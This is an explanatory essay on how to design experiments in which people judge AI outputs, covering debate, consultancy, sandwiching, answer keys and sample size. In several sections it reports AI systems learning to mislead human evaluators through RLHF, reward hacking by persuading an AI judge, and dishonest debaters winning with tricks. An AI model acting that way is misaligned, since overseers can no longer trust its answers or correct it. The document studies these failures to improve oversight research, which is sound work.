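# Designing experiments on how people judge AI outputs: conflicting requirements and how to weigh them

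## What these experiments test and what is asked of them

In a human-judgement experiment, people assess the outputs of an AI system, or something that stands in for those outputs, under conditions a researcher sets. These people, called judges, decide whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. The researcher knows the correct answer independently of the judges (the ground truth) and counts how often they reach it. Researchers run these studies because the usual methods of alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people want, rely on human assessments, and there are good reasons to doubt that those assessments are always sound.

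### Why errors in judging matter

The most familiar of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the first model until its outputs score well with the reward model. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note that human judgement also enters when people curate training data, audit AI systems and supervise them in operation. They argue that researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social properties of these judgements.

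Judges' errors do damage here when they are systematic. Suppose a rating equals the true quality of an output, plus a bias that depends on some feature of the output, such as its length or confident tone, plus random noise. Averaging over enough ratings shrinks the noise towards zero, but the bias stays however many people rate. Training against the averaged ratings then rewards the favoured feature as well as quality, and where the feature is easier to produce than quality, training will mostly produce the feature. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as possible sources of systematic error.

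Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect. They trained a language model that answers questions about long passages (about 5,000 tokens on average, or several thousand words) and argues for its answers, using a reward model built from human evaluations of such arguments. Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, with access to the passage and three minutes per question. Approval rose by 6 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after, although nobody had asked the model to mislead them. The model was small even for 2024, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length, so the increase may not be as large with unhurried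 judges. Still, an increase is what one would expect if training favors errors that judges tend to miss.

The difficulty remains when a language model replaces the human judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics tasks with another model's ratings as the reward (RLAIF is RLHF with AI feedback in place of human feedback). They report that convincing the judge is often easier than solving the task, and that training directly on the judge's ratings led to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

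### Supervising answers that the judge cannot check

The problem gets harder when the model knows more than the judge. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), which shaped most later experiments of this kind, gives an everyday example. A traveller asks an AI assistant where to go on holiday, and it answers "Bali". She knows her own tastes but little about flights, seasons or passport rules, and she has no practical way of finding out whether a better answer exists. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people in this position supervise AI systems. Lack of expertise is one reason people need such methods, and AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* also lists cost and time as reasons. AISI describes the general strategy as reducing a hard problem to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

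In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Irving proposed the idea in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In the holiday example, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska side points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The Bali side replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, the Alaska side has no further reply, and Bali wins. The traveller, as the judge, can decide by assessing the one line of argument the debaters chose to contest, without comparing every possible destination. If both debaters argue well, the lack of a further objection is evidence that no good one exists.

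Irving and Askell hypothesize that the best play in debate produces true and useful answers, but whether it does depends on the judge. They think of debate as an amplifier. It could help a judge who drops a bias once someone points it out, but a judge who welcomes any argument that feeds her bias could do worse than she would alone. They suspect that a threshold of judging ability separates the two cases, though they call this only an intuition. They leave open which side of the threshold most people fall on, which is a question for experiments.

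In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter, with no opponent, and the judge accepts or rejects it. An adviser told to argue for Bali would describe the beaches and leave out the passport. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the experimenter assigns the correct answer in 50% of cases, so the judge can infer nothing from which answer the adviser supports. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, and the choice is informative because a competent adviser will usually choose correctly. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time, and that many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser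 obscured the relevant evidence.

Sandwiching is a way of testing such protocols. The model being supervised knows more than the judges but less than the experts who supply the correct answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed the arrangement in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. In the traveller's case, the assistant would know passport rules better than she does, and a passport official would settle afterwards who was right. The experts take no part in the judging, but their answers make it possible to score the judges on questions the judges could not have answered alone.

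*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of a study with these protocols. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most of the public. They chose before seeing any argument and again after a debate or a consultancy, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater or adviser. Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate did better, but its judges started lower and finished not very far above the 50% expected from guessing.

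### Control, validity and power

Control means holding everything constant except the factor under test, so that the researcher can attribute a difference in results to that factor. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used control to test whether rhetorical tricks sway the judge of a debate. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then regenerated one side's argument and rebuttal with a trick built in, such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy, and left the other side's words unchanged. The manipulated side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half, so a shift towards that side could not simply reflect its having the better case. Among 369 judges, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

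Even here the control is incomplete, because the versions meant to test verbosity differed in more than length: they also gained a supporting reason. Liu and colleagues also kept a rewritten debate only if the trick had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to tricks that had already shown some effect on models.

Ecological validity now usually means how closely a study's materials, people and conditions match the setting its conclusion is about. Carro and colleagues describe limited ecological validity as a weakness of their own experiment. Their questions were hard because the subject was obscure, whereas the tasks for which people will most need oversight are hard because they take many steps of reasoning.

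The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who introduced the term "ecological validity" in the middle of the twentieth century, used it more narrowly. He meant how well a cue that a person can perceive indicates something she cannot perceive directly, in the environment where she has to act. For example, the ecological validity of a confident tone as a sign that an answer is correct would be the correlation between the two. He used a different term, "representative design", for the match between an experiment's situations and those outside the laboratory. The narrow sense is still useful for describing results such as that of Wen and colleagues, which can be described as training making persuasiveness a worse cue to correctness, because the wrong answers became persuasive too.

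A finding has external validity if it holds for people, materials, settings and times other than those in the study. This is more likely when the study resembles the target setting, but resemblance does not guarantee it, and a finding from an artificial setting may still hold elsewhere. The choice of judge can matter a great deal. When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges of debates from the same set of questions, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the drop was not statistically significant. A researcher who had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 as a stand-in for people would have formed a different view of debate. For this reason, Irving and Askell trust relative results more. They expect a finding that one form of debate reliably beats another to be more likely to hold for future AI systems than a finding that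 a given form reaches the truth with some fixed confidence.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Carro and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed at least 200 participants to have that chance of detecting a medium-sized effect in their design. Liu and colleagues found a clear effect when they pooled all four kinds of trick (p = .002). The separate estimates for each trick were about as large, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant because the plan provided only about 80 judges per trick. The study therefore leaves open whether any one trick, such as jargon, has an effect.

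### Nine requirements for a debate task

When Irving and Askell wrote their paper, no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so they proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge. OpenAI's short announcement of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), explains that people can debate whatever questions a researcher likes, and that what researchers learn from them may transfer to machines. The experiment tests whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. If a researcher picks debaters at random and the honest ones win, this result isn't enough, because the liars may simply have lacked the practice that a trained AI system would have.

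The choice of task determines whether an experiment can answer this question. Irving and Askell list nine things to look for in a task, two of which they say are not strictly required.

1. The experimenter knows the true answer. Debate is intended for questions with no other source of truth, since developers could train a model directly on such a source if they had one. But on those questions nothing would show whether the winning side was right. So experiments have to begin with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not.
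2. The false answer is plausible. If the truth is obvious, or nobody can build a decent case against it, honest debaters will win however poor the judge is. For the same reason the judge must not know the answer in advance.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise the experimenter could put the question straight to the judge, and debate would have nothing to add.
4. A definitive argument is longer than the debate allows. If one debater can write out a full proof while ignoring the opponent, the exchange between the two goes untested. Choices between simple gambles may fail on this count, because a short calculation can settle them and leave the dishonest side with little to say.
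5. The judge can check some facts, either by recognising them as true once a debater presents them or by looking them up. Consider a coin flip that both debaters saw and the judge did not. One says heads, the other says tails, and no amount of debate will help.
6. There are no "tells". A tell is an involuntary sign of lying, such as a change of voice, an averted gaze or the extra time it takes to invent something. If judges catch liars this way, honesty wins for a reason that would not apply to an AI debater. Showing judges a finished transcript removes many tells, though perhaps not all.
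7. There is enough data. Statistical significance takes a large pool of questions, judges and debaters, and the demand multiplies because every variation on the rules, and every way of helping the judges, is a further hypothesis to test.
8. The task engages a known bias (optional). This would show whether debate helps judges to set a prejudice aside or strengthens it. Irving and Askell mention a study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés under white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and found that the name alone changed the chance of a response. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview. Most people agree that the name should not decide it, and that much ground truth is enough to work with.
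9. The task is realistic (ideally). The questions should resemble those for which people will want to use AI, in science, mathematics or ethics for example, because that is where the conclusions will have to hold.

Two of these difficulties have changed now that AI systems can do the debating. A model has no face or voice to reveal that it is lying, and it can produce as many debates as the budget allows. Finding good liars is still difficult, however. Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to reason consistently with its assigned side, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on one position and leave the judge with nothing to decide.

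Irving and Askell say that several of the requirements are in tension. They summarize the requirements for known answers and plausible falsehoods as "not too hard" and "not too easy". Any restriction on the type of question reduces the supply of questions, judges or debaters. People with the expertise to debate an interesting question may be bad at lying about it, and testing for ethical bias may lead to subjects on which people disagree too much for a reliable answer to exist. Irving and Askell propose running many different experiments that each cover some of the requirements, starting with synthetic tasks and working up to realistic ones. They acknowledge that this takes longer and may miss how the requirements interact. They worry most about a false positive, an experiment that makes an alignment method look sound when it is not.

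### A synthetic task scored against the list

They had already built one such task, a website for debates about a single image. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. One debater argues for what the picture shows and the other lies. Both can draw rectangles on the image to support their claims, but the judge sees only the rectangles. At the end each debater may reveal one pixel, the only kind of evidence in the debate that cannot be a lie.

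In the paper's example, the honest debater marks a long, floppy ear. The liar marks part of the same region and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater answers that the cat's head would then have to be at a particular spot, where there is only brick. The liar claims the animal is behind the bricks. The honest debater replies that this would leave a visible edge, and marks a place where the edge should be but isn't. The liar resigns. Each answer commits the liar to a claim about a smaller patch of the image, until one pixel is enough to expose the lie. In informal play, the honest side won most of the time.

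| Requirement | Single-pixel image debate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True answer known | Anyone who sees the image knows it | Met |
| Plausible false answer | A judge with one or two pixels can rule out almost nothing | Met |
| Debaters know more | Only they see the image | Met |
| Definitive argument too long | It would be a huge list of pixels and their relations | Met |
| Checkable facts | The revealed pixels | Met |
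| No tells | The judge can easily force them | Not met |
| Enough data | The supply of images is endless, though judges and debaters still need recruiting | Met for questions |
| Known bias (optional) | No obvious connection to any | Not met |
| Realistic task (ideally) | Nobody needs this kind of help to recognise a dog | Not met |

The failure on tells is worse than it looks. A judge can ask both debaters to spend fifteen seconds naming as many details of the picture as they can. The honest one reads them off, and the liar has to invent them at speed. The trick works in favour of honesty, so an experimenter who overlooked it would take a weakness of human liars for a strength of debate. Irving and Askell did not trust the informal results for this reason and held back from a full version of the experiment. (Debates between human experts before a lay judge, which they also tried, are more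 realistic but share the problem of tells.)

Replacing the people with software removes the tells. *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) also included a version of debate with an image classifier as judge, and *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* later improved on it. The judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells, and software picks the cells that best serve each side against that particular judge. This comes close to the optimal debaters that Irving and Askell asked for, with perfect control and as much data as needed. When the judge had trained only on randomly chosen cells, consultancy became less accurate as the adviser grew more capable, on all six sets of images, while debate's accuracy held steady. Once the judges had trained on the protocol, debate was only about as effective as consultancy, which is a reason for caution when testing debate with untrained judges. The experiment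 doesn't measure how people judge, because no people took part.

### Where the requirements collide

Nobody has settled how to design these studies. The Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI leads, asks researchers to investigate the experimental design of human studies of oversight protocols and to run small trials that would improve later ones. AISI cites as a precedent early human debates at OpenAI, in which dishonest debaters found that they could win with ambiguous language or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. A British government announcement of February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, puts the fund at £27 million and reports its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

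The 2019 list is about debate, but similar conflicts arise with any protocol. Methodologists knew about such conflicts long before they came up in AI research. Joseph McGrath argued that no single study can maximize control, realism and generality at once, and Douglas Mook argued that some studies do not need realism at all.

The need for questions with known answers conflicts with the need for hard, realistic ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. According to the paper, much of alignment research consists of such tasks. Fuzzy tasks are among those where oversight matters most, but experimenters have no answer key for them.

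Controlling the AI's behaviour conflicts with letting it arise naturally. Liu and colleagues know exactly what they changed in each debate, but not whether training would ever produce the same tricks. Wen and colleagues let training produce the misleading behaviour, so they know it can arise that way, but they had to work out from their evaluators' comments what the model was doing differently.

Researchers face a similar choice when they set the error rate. An adviser who is wrong half the time gives them plenty of wrong answers on which to test the judges, but the experiment then leaves out a difficulty of auditing a reliable AI system. AISI points out that when almost all the work is acceptable, it is hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure.

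Requiring realistic judges makes it harder to recruit a large sample. Wen and colleagues recruited ten computing or electronics students with Python experience to evaluate computer programs. Liu and colleagues needed only fluent English speakers who could follow a detective story, and ended up with 369.

All of these requirements also conflict with keeping costs down. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lists the expense of human labels as a drawback of RLHF, and experiments face the same problem. Expert answer keys, specialist judges and longer sessions all use money that could pay for a larger sample.

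## Choosing questions: known answers against difficulty and realism

Researchers can score a judge only on questions with known answers, but oversight is needed most on questions without them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, lists this mismatch as a fundamental difficulty in verifying any method of scalable oversight.

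To get round this, experimenters choose questions that somebody can answer but the judges can't. The judges then stand in for everyone facing a more capable system. This only works if judges who do well on questions with an answer key would also do well on questions without one. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell treat this as an open question. If judging ability does not carry over between domains, they would have little confidence that it carries over to the new arguments of highly capable debaters. The more the test questions differ from the ones that matter, the more the experiment depends on judging ability carrying over.

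A researcher can put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text the answer depends on, allowing too little time to read it, choosing subjects the judge has never studied, or using problems that only experts or a computer program can settle. These methods produce different kinds of ignorance, and a protocol that helps with one kind may not help with another.

### Hiding a text, or limiting the time to read it

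Much of the early human evidence on debate comes from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions. Most of its passages are science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People who have read the whole story can usually answer questions that others can't, so careful readers can supply the answer key.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, let judges see the story for only 90 seconds. Fourteen freelance writers who had read the stories in full wrote the arguments. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, in at most 500 characters and with one to three quotations from the story. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, three to a question, who chose between the two answers after seeing the story alone, the story and the quotations, or the story,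 the quotations and the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong option was one that had tempted hurried readers and that careful readers had considered the best of the wrong ones. Quotations raised accuracy on these questions from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

The two writers had worked independently, and the lack of rebuttals might have been the problem. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore paid writers to add counter-arguments. They also recruited better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 freelancers after a pilot, and raised the time limit to five minutes. Judges who saw only quotations were right 74.8% of the time, while those who also read arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the counter-arguments.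 These differences were not statistically significant. Judges could abstain, and when the researchers changed the payments to encourage this, the arguments still didn't help.

These experiments were fairly cheap per question. In the first study, writers earned $18 a story plus bonuses averaging $7.43 for about 14 arguments, or roughly $1.80 an argument. Judges earned 15 cents a question, plus 40 cents if they were right. A question with two arguments and three judgements therefore cost around $5, excluding platform fees, recruitment and the pilot judges. Writers in the second study earned about $20 an hour.

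A time limit is an easy way to keep almost anyone ignorant of almost any long text, and it puts the judge in a position like that of a supervisor who is short of time. But the judge can still ignore the arguments and skim the story. About a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey in the first study said they mistrusted the arguments and chose to ignore them. The limit may also have mattered less than it seems. In pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, accuracy barely changed, and in the main study the median worker submitted an answer after about a minute. Parrish and colleagues say that the limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked.

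Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) could not read the story. They saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as verbatim. Judges could question the debaters and end the session when they liked. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Most were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people, against 74% of 96 consultancies with a human adviser (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 as debater or adviser, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so the advantage of debate appeared only when people did the arguing.

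This design was slow to run, and nearly a year passed between the first pilots and the final results. Debaters had to read each story first, and nobody could judge two questions about the same story because the first debate would have given away part of the plot. As a result, skilled judges were scarcer than questions.

These three studies do not establish that debate works once the text is hidden, because they did not make the same comparison. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with no arguments. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and none of their judges saw quotations without any argument. They also changed several other things. Their debates had no fixed length and averaged 2.7 rounds, and the judge could ask questions. They think these changes and the hidden text all contributed. To find out which mattered, a researcher would have to vary them separately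 in a single experiment.

### Finding the evidence or judging the argument

A judge in a hidden-text debate is at a disadvantage mainly because she hasn't read the story, and each quotation reduces that disadvantage a little. A protocol could therefore raise her accuracy just by showing her the right sentence, without helping her reason better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* raises this objection, noting that the advantage of debate weakens when the judge can see the passage, and cites a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues and the two by Parrish and colleagues.

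The first Parrish study gives the objection some support, since the quotations raised accuracy by about five points and the arguments did not raise it further. The errors in the study by Michael and colleagues also support it. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence, a piece of text, from a dishonest adviser.

Still, the amount of text revealed cannot be the whole explanation. Human advisers in consultancy revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with the debaters. It seems to matter who chooses the quotations. A dishonest adviser can quote at length and leave out the one line that would expose her, but an opponent will supply it. Supplying that line is still a matter of finding evidence, so I think a critic could fairly say that the design tests search more than reasoning.

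The design is useful because it creates a clear gap between what debaters and judges know, with answers the researcher can score. The stories are fiction, so general knowledge helps judges little. Before the debate began, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. The researcher can also control the size of the gap by limiting how much debaters quote. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 250 characters of quotation per turn, so a round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. Finding evidence is also a real part of oversight, because a supervisor with more documents than she can read depends on someone else to pick out the important ones.

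The design is weakest where knowledge cannot be quoted. Michael and colleagues give the examples of an expert's trained intuition and patterns learned from many cases, where no short passage would settle a dispute. They also note that their judges began with no strong opinion, so the experiment could not show whether debate overcomes prejudice.

Questions about hidden stories are also a poor test of long chains of reasoning. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates at OpenAI about simple but counterintuitive physics problems. Michael and colleagues report that a dishonest debater in those debates could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could confidently say which step had failed. They did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates about stories. Other differences in their protocol may have contributed, but a dishonest debater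 also has little room for such an argument when a few quotations can settle the dispute, so a protocol that works on hidden stories could still fail on physics problems.

Difficulty also matters within the hidden-text design. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports results separately for easy and hard questions. Debate beat ordinary consultancy by nine points on both (82.5% against 73.5% on easy questions, 65.7% against 56.7% on hard ones). In double consultancy, the judge reads a separate case for each answer, but the two sides do not rebut each other. Debate beat double consultancy by only 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. These differences are small and may be noise, but a researcher who had used only easy questions would have seen no sign that rebuttal adds anything.

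### Subjects the judge has not studied

A researcher can ask about subjects the judges know little about instead of hiding a text from them. This is closer to ordinary ignorance, and the judges can see everything the AI system sees. But people's knowledge is uneven, and the researcher may not know who knows what.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) put Cotra's sandwiching proposal into practice. Participants could chat with an unreliable language model before answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, and from QuALITY under a time limit. On both, people with the model substantially outperformed the model alone and did better than they had without help. This was encouraging because it seemed to show that people can tell when the model is wrong. The researchers suggested that participants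 had succeeded by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

*Confirmation bias* reports a reanalysis of the transcripts that casts doubt on whether cross-examination produced the gains on MMLU. Participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered wrongly (4.5 on average against 5.6; p = 0.013), and accuracy was highest when they had sent none. Each further message went with a 7% drop in the odds of a correct answer, whereas the odds might be expected to rise if cross-examination had produced the gains. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. On QuALITY, conversation length made no significant difference in either dataset.

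The reanalysis suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. The evidence is indirect, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same correlation even if cross-examination helped. The paper claims only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. The strategy also wouldn't have worked on QuALITY, where participants had no time to read the story and so had few answers of their own, and Bowman and colleagues' result on that task still stands.

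A little arithmetic shows why the strategy matters. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions, recognises that she knows them, and defers to the model on the others. Suppose also that the model is right with probability *m* on every question. Then:

- the model alone scores *m*
- the judge with the model scores *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*
- the gain over the model alone is *k*(1 − *m*)

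If she knows 40% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time, the pair scores 82%, which is 12 points more than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the pair scores 97% and the gain falls to 2 points. In both cases, the gain comes entirely from questions she could have answered without help, and she accepts all the model's errors on the others. As models improve, the remaining errors will mostly be on questions she can't answer, where the strategy provides no oversight.

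Researchers can guard against this by choosing questions that hardly any judge can answer, which brings *k* close to zero. The experiments in *Confirmation bias* used questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. In the first experiment, participants were right 55% of the time before getting help, and with help they did no better than the model alone. Researchers should in any case report the accuracy of the model alone, because if they compare assisted judges only with unassisted ones, deferring to a good model will look like successful oversight.

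People may also hold false beliefs about unfamiliar subjects. Carro and colleagues used supersonic aircraft as one topic, and someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to get more specific questions about them wrong too. Real supervisors have misconceptions as well, so this makes the task more realistic than a debate about a story the judge doesn't know. But the researcher then needs to know what each judge believed at the start.

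### Asking for the judge's belief first

A judge who is right after a debate may have been right before it. To measure the debate's effect, experimenters can have another group answer without any help, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2024. Experimenters can also ask each judge for an answer and a confidence level before the debate and again at the end.

Asking the same person twice also shows who changed their mind. Suppose 50 of 100 judges start with the right answer. One protocol corrects 20 of the others and misleads nobody, so 70 judges finish right. Another corrects 35 but misleads 15 of the 50 who started right, so 70 again finish right. To detect changes in both directions, Carro and colleagues designed their questions so that about half of the judges would start with the wrong general belief.

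In their results, debate leads consultancy by 8.8 percentage points in final accuracy but by 18.8 points in improvement from initial accuracy, and neither figure is obviously the right one. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen even if the debates had only led everyone to guess again. An analysis that adjusts final answers for initial ones will usually be better than either comparison.

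Probabilities carry more information than a choice between two answers. Michael and colleagues asked judges for a probability at every turn and scored the last one as

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times she chose to continue. Judges maximise their expected score by reporting what they really believe, and the small penalty discourages them from dragging out the session until they have seen the whole story. With a first probability on record, the researcher can also calculate how much the judge learned, as log₂(final probability ÷ initial probability). A judge who moves from 50% to 90% on the correct answer gains 0.85 bits. One who moves from 50% to 10% loses 2.3 bits, so confident mistakes count heavily. By this measure, debates between people conveyed 0.09 bits per round and human consultancies 0.01,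 a much larger contrast than 84% against 74%.

Recording initial answers and confidence also lets a researcher calculate what each judge would have scored by keeping her own answer when she was confident and taking the model's answer otherwise. If a protocol doesn't beat that score, it may have added nothing to simple deference. This comparison is relevant to the reanalysis of Bowman and colleagues.

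The drawback is that asking the judge for an answer before the debate may change how she judges it. She may anchor on her answer and read the debate for support, which would make the protocol look weaker than it would with an uncommitted judge. How serious this is depends on the setting. *Confirmation bias* describes a judge with neutral beliefs as the ideal case, but predicts that evaluators will often have a view beforehand or will already have seen the AI system's answer. Asking such evaluators for a first answer is less of a distortion.

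Researchers can measure the effect of asking for a first answer by asking only half of the judges in each condition for one. With a treatment and a control group, this is called a Solomon four-group design. It splits the sample into more groups, so it needs more judges. Researchers can use fewer judges if they instead ask afterwards about a different statement on the same topic, as Carro and colleagues did in some of their experiments. The judge then can't repeat her first answer, although she may still hold on to the belief behind it.

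### Questions that experts or programs can settle

Irving and Askell proposed debates between two experts, judged by a layperson. The subject could be science, law, a sport or a local custom, as long as the judge doesn't know it. Whatever the two experts, or their field, agree on counts as the correct answer. Irving and Askell say this only approximates the truth but is good enough for informative experiments. Suitable debaters are hard to find and may be expensive.

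They tried a few such debates informally, on theoretical computer science. One was about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal. The lay judge sided with the liar because she had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert, who couldn't tell what she was thinking, never corrected her. In a second debate, they let the judge ask questions. As the first debate showed, a question can be hard for a judge for reasons unrelated to the knowledge gap the researcher wanted to create. Such misunderstandings are common even with simpler material. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges had misread or misinterpreted the question in 17% of the debates that ended with the wrong answer.

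Answer keys contain errors too. To find questions that were hard but had a clear answer, Michael and colleagues used only those that every careful reader had answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong. Despite this strict filter, debaters who had read the stories rated 10% of the official answers as arguable and another 3% as probably or definitely wrong. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that an ideal judge would score only about 92.5%.

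Such errors also hide differences between protocols. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the answers in a two-option test are marked wrongly, and that these errors are unrelated to the judges' mistakes. A judge whose true accuracy is *a* will then appear to score

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

and any difference between two protocols shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. With *e* at 7.5%, a true difference of 10 points shows up as 8.5. With *e* at 20%, which is conceivable on questions where experts disagree, it shows up as 6, and the study needs a much larger sample to detect it. Choosing more realistic questions can therefore weaken an experiment even if the judges behave exactly as before.

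Problems that a program can check avoid most of this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used 976 competitive-programming problems, for which a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and 120 abstract puzzles in which the answer must match a hidden grid exactly. The judge sees the whole problem and a proposed solution, so no quotation can give the answer away. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. This suggests that researchers could test a set of questions in advance by having the adviser and the judge classify the same answers separately and measuring any gap in accuracy.

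All the judges in that study were language models, so their scores don't show how hard the puzzles would be for people. The two models that judged the puzzles could solve only 12.5% and 28.8% of them unaided. More questions of this kind are hard to find. The researchers surveyed the available benchmarks and report that most either were too easy for current models or had unreliable labels. They also consider it an open question whether their finding applies to work that no program can check.

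The ratings below are rough. Supply means the number of questions a researcher could use, which depends partly on finding judges who don't already know the answers.

| Type of question | Certainty of the answer | Difficulty for the judge | Realism | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story hidden from the judge | High, with some arguable answers | High and adjustable | Low to moderate, since the judge mainly lacks access to a text | Good, but a judge can use each story only once |
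| Story with a time limit | High, with some arguable answers | Moderate, since skimming helps | Moderate, for supervisors who are short of time | Good |
| General exam questions | Fairly high | Uneven, since judges know some answers | Moderate | Large |
| Specialist or obscure topics | Fairly high | High, with first answers often near chance | Moderate to high | Limited, since researchers may have to write the questions |
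| Disputes between experts | Approximate | High, but judges may misread the question | High | Small and expensive |
| Code and puzzles with automatic checks | Very high | High for some model judges, needs piloting with people | High for programming, low for puzzles | Good for code, small for puzzles |
| Open research questions | None yet | High | Very high | Large, but nobody can score the answers |

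## Producing the AI's behaviour: planted errors, human actors and trained models

A hard question with a reliable answer key tests a judge only if someone or something makes a decent case for the wrong answer. The quality of that case can decide the result. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 80% of consultancies with GPT-4 as the adviser but in only 74% with a human adviser. The gap may be noise, but if it is real, the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 was worse than the human advisers at arguing for wrong answers.

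In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell ask whether the *winning* strategy is honest, which depends on how judges do against the best liar they could face. They suggest letting debaters practise against each other and keeping the ones who win most, but they concede that a better strategy might still exist. A judge's failures are therefore more informative than successes, because a strong adversary could use any weakness that a weak one exploits and might also find others.

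Researchers can script the AI's words, have people plant errors in its work, have people play the AI, prompt a model to argue, select a model's most persuasive arguments, or train a model against the judge. Methods later in this list generally give researchers less control but are more realistic.

### Scripting the manipulation

Liu and colleagues planned their debates almost sentence by sentence. They made 68 debates from four detective stories. Each story had one plain debate and sixteen manipulated ones (four tricks, applied to either side, in two variants). In every debate, both sides set out facts, then accuse their suspects, then rebut each other. A language model wrote the text from a plan that specified the evidence for each turn, and neither side could invent evidence.

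The manipulated side used one of four tricks in its argument and rebuttal. With anchoring, it picked one early fact and measured everything later against it. With jargon, it described ordinary evidence in technical language, for example calling a slip in a witness's account "a localized temporal inconsistency". The other two tricks were logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two explanations, and extra length. Each judge read one debate.

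The raw numbers behind the pooled shift of 8.6 points towards the manipulated side are worth a look.

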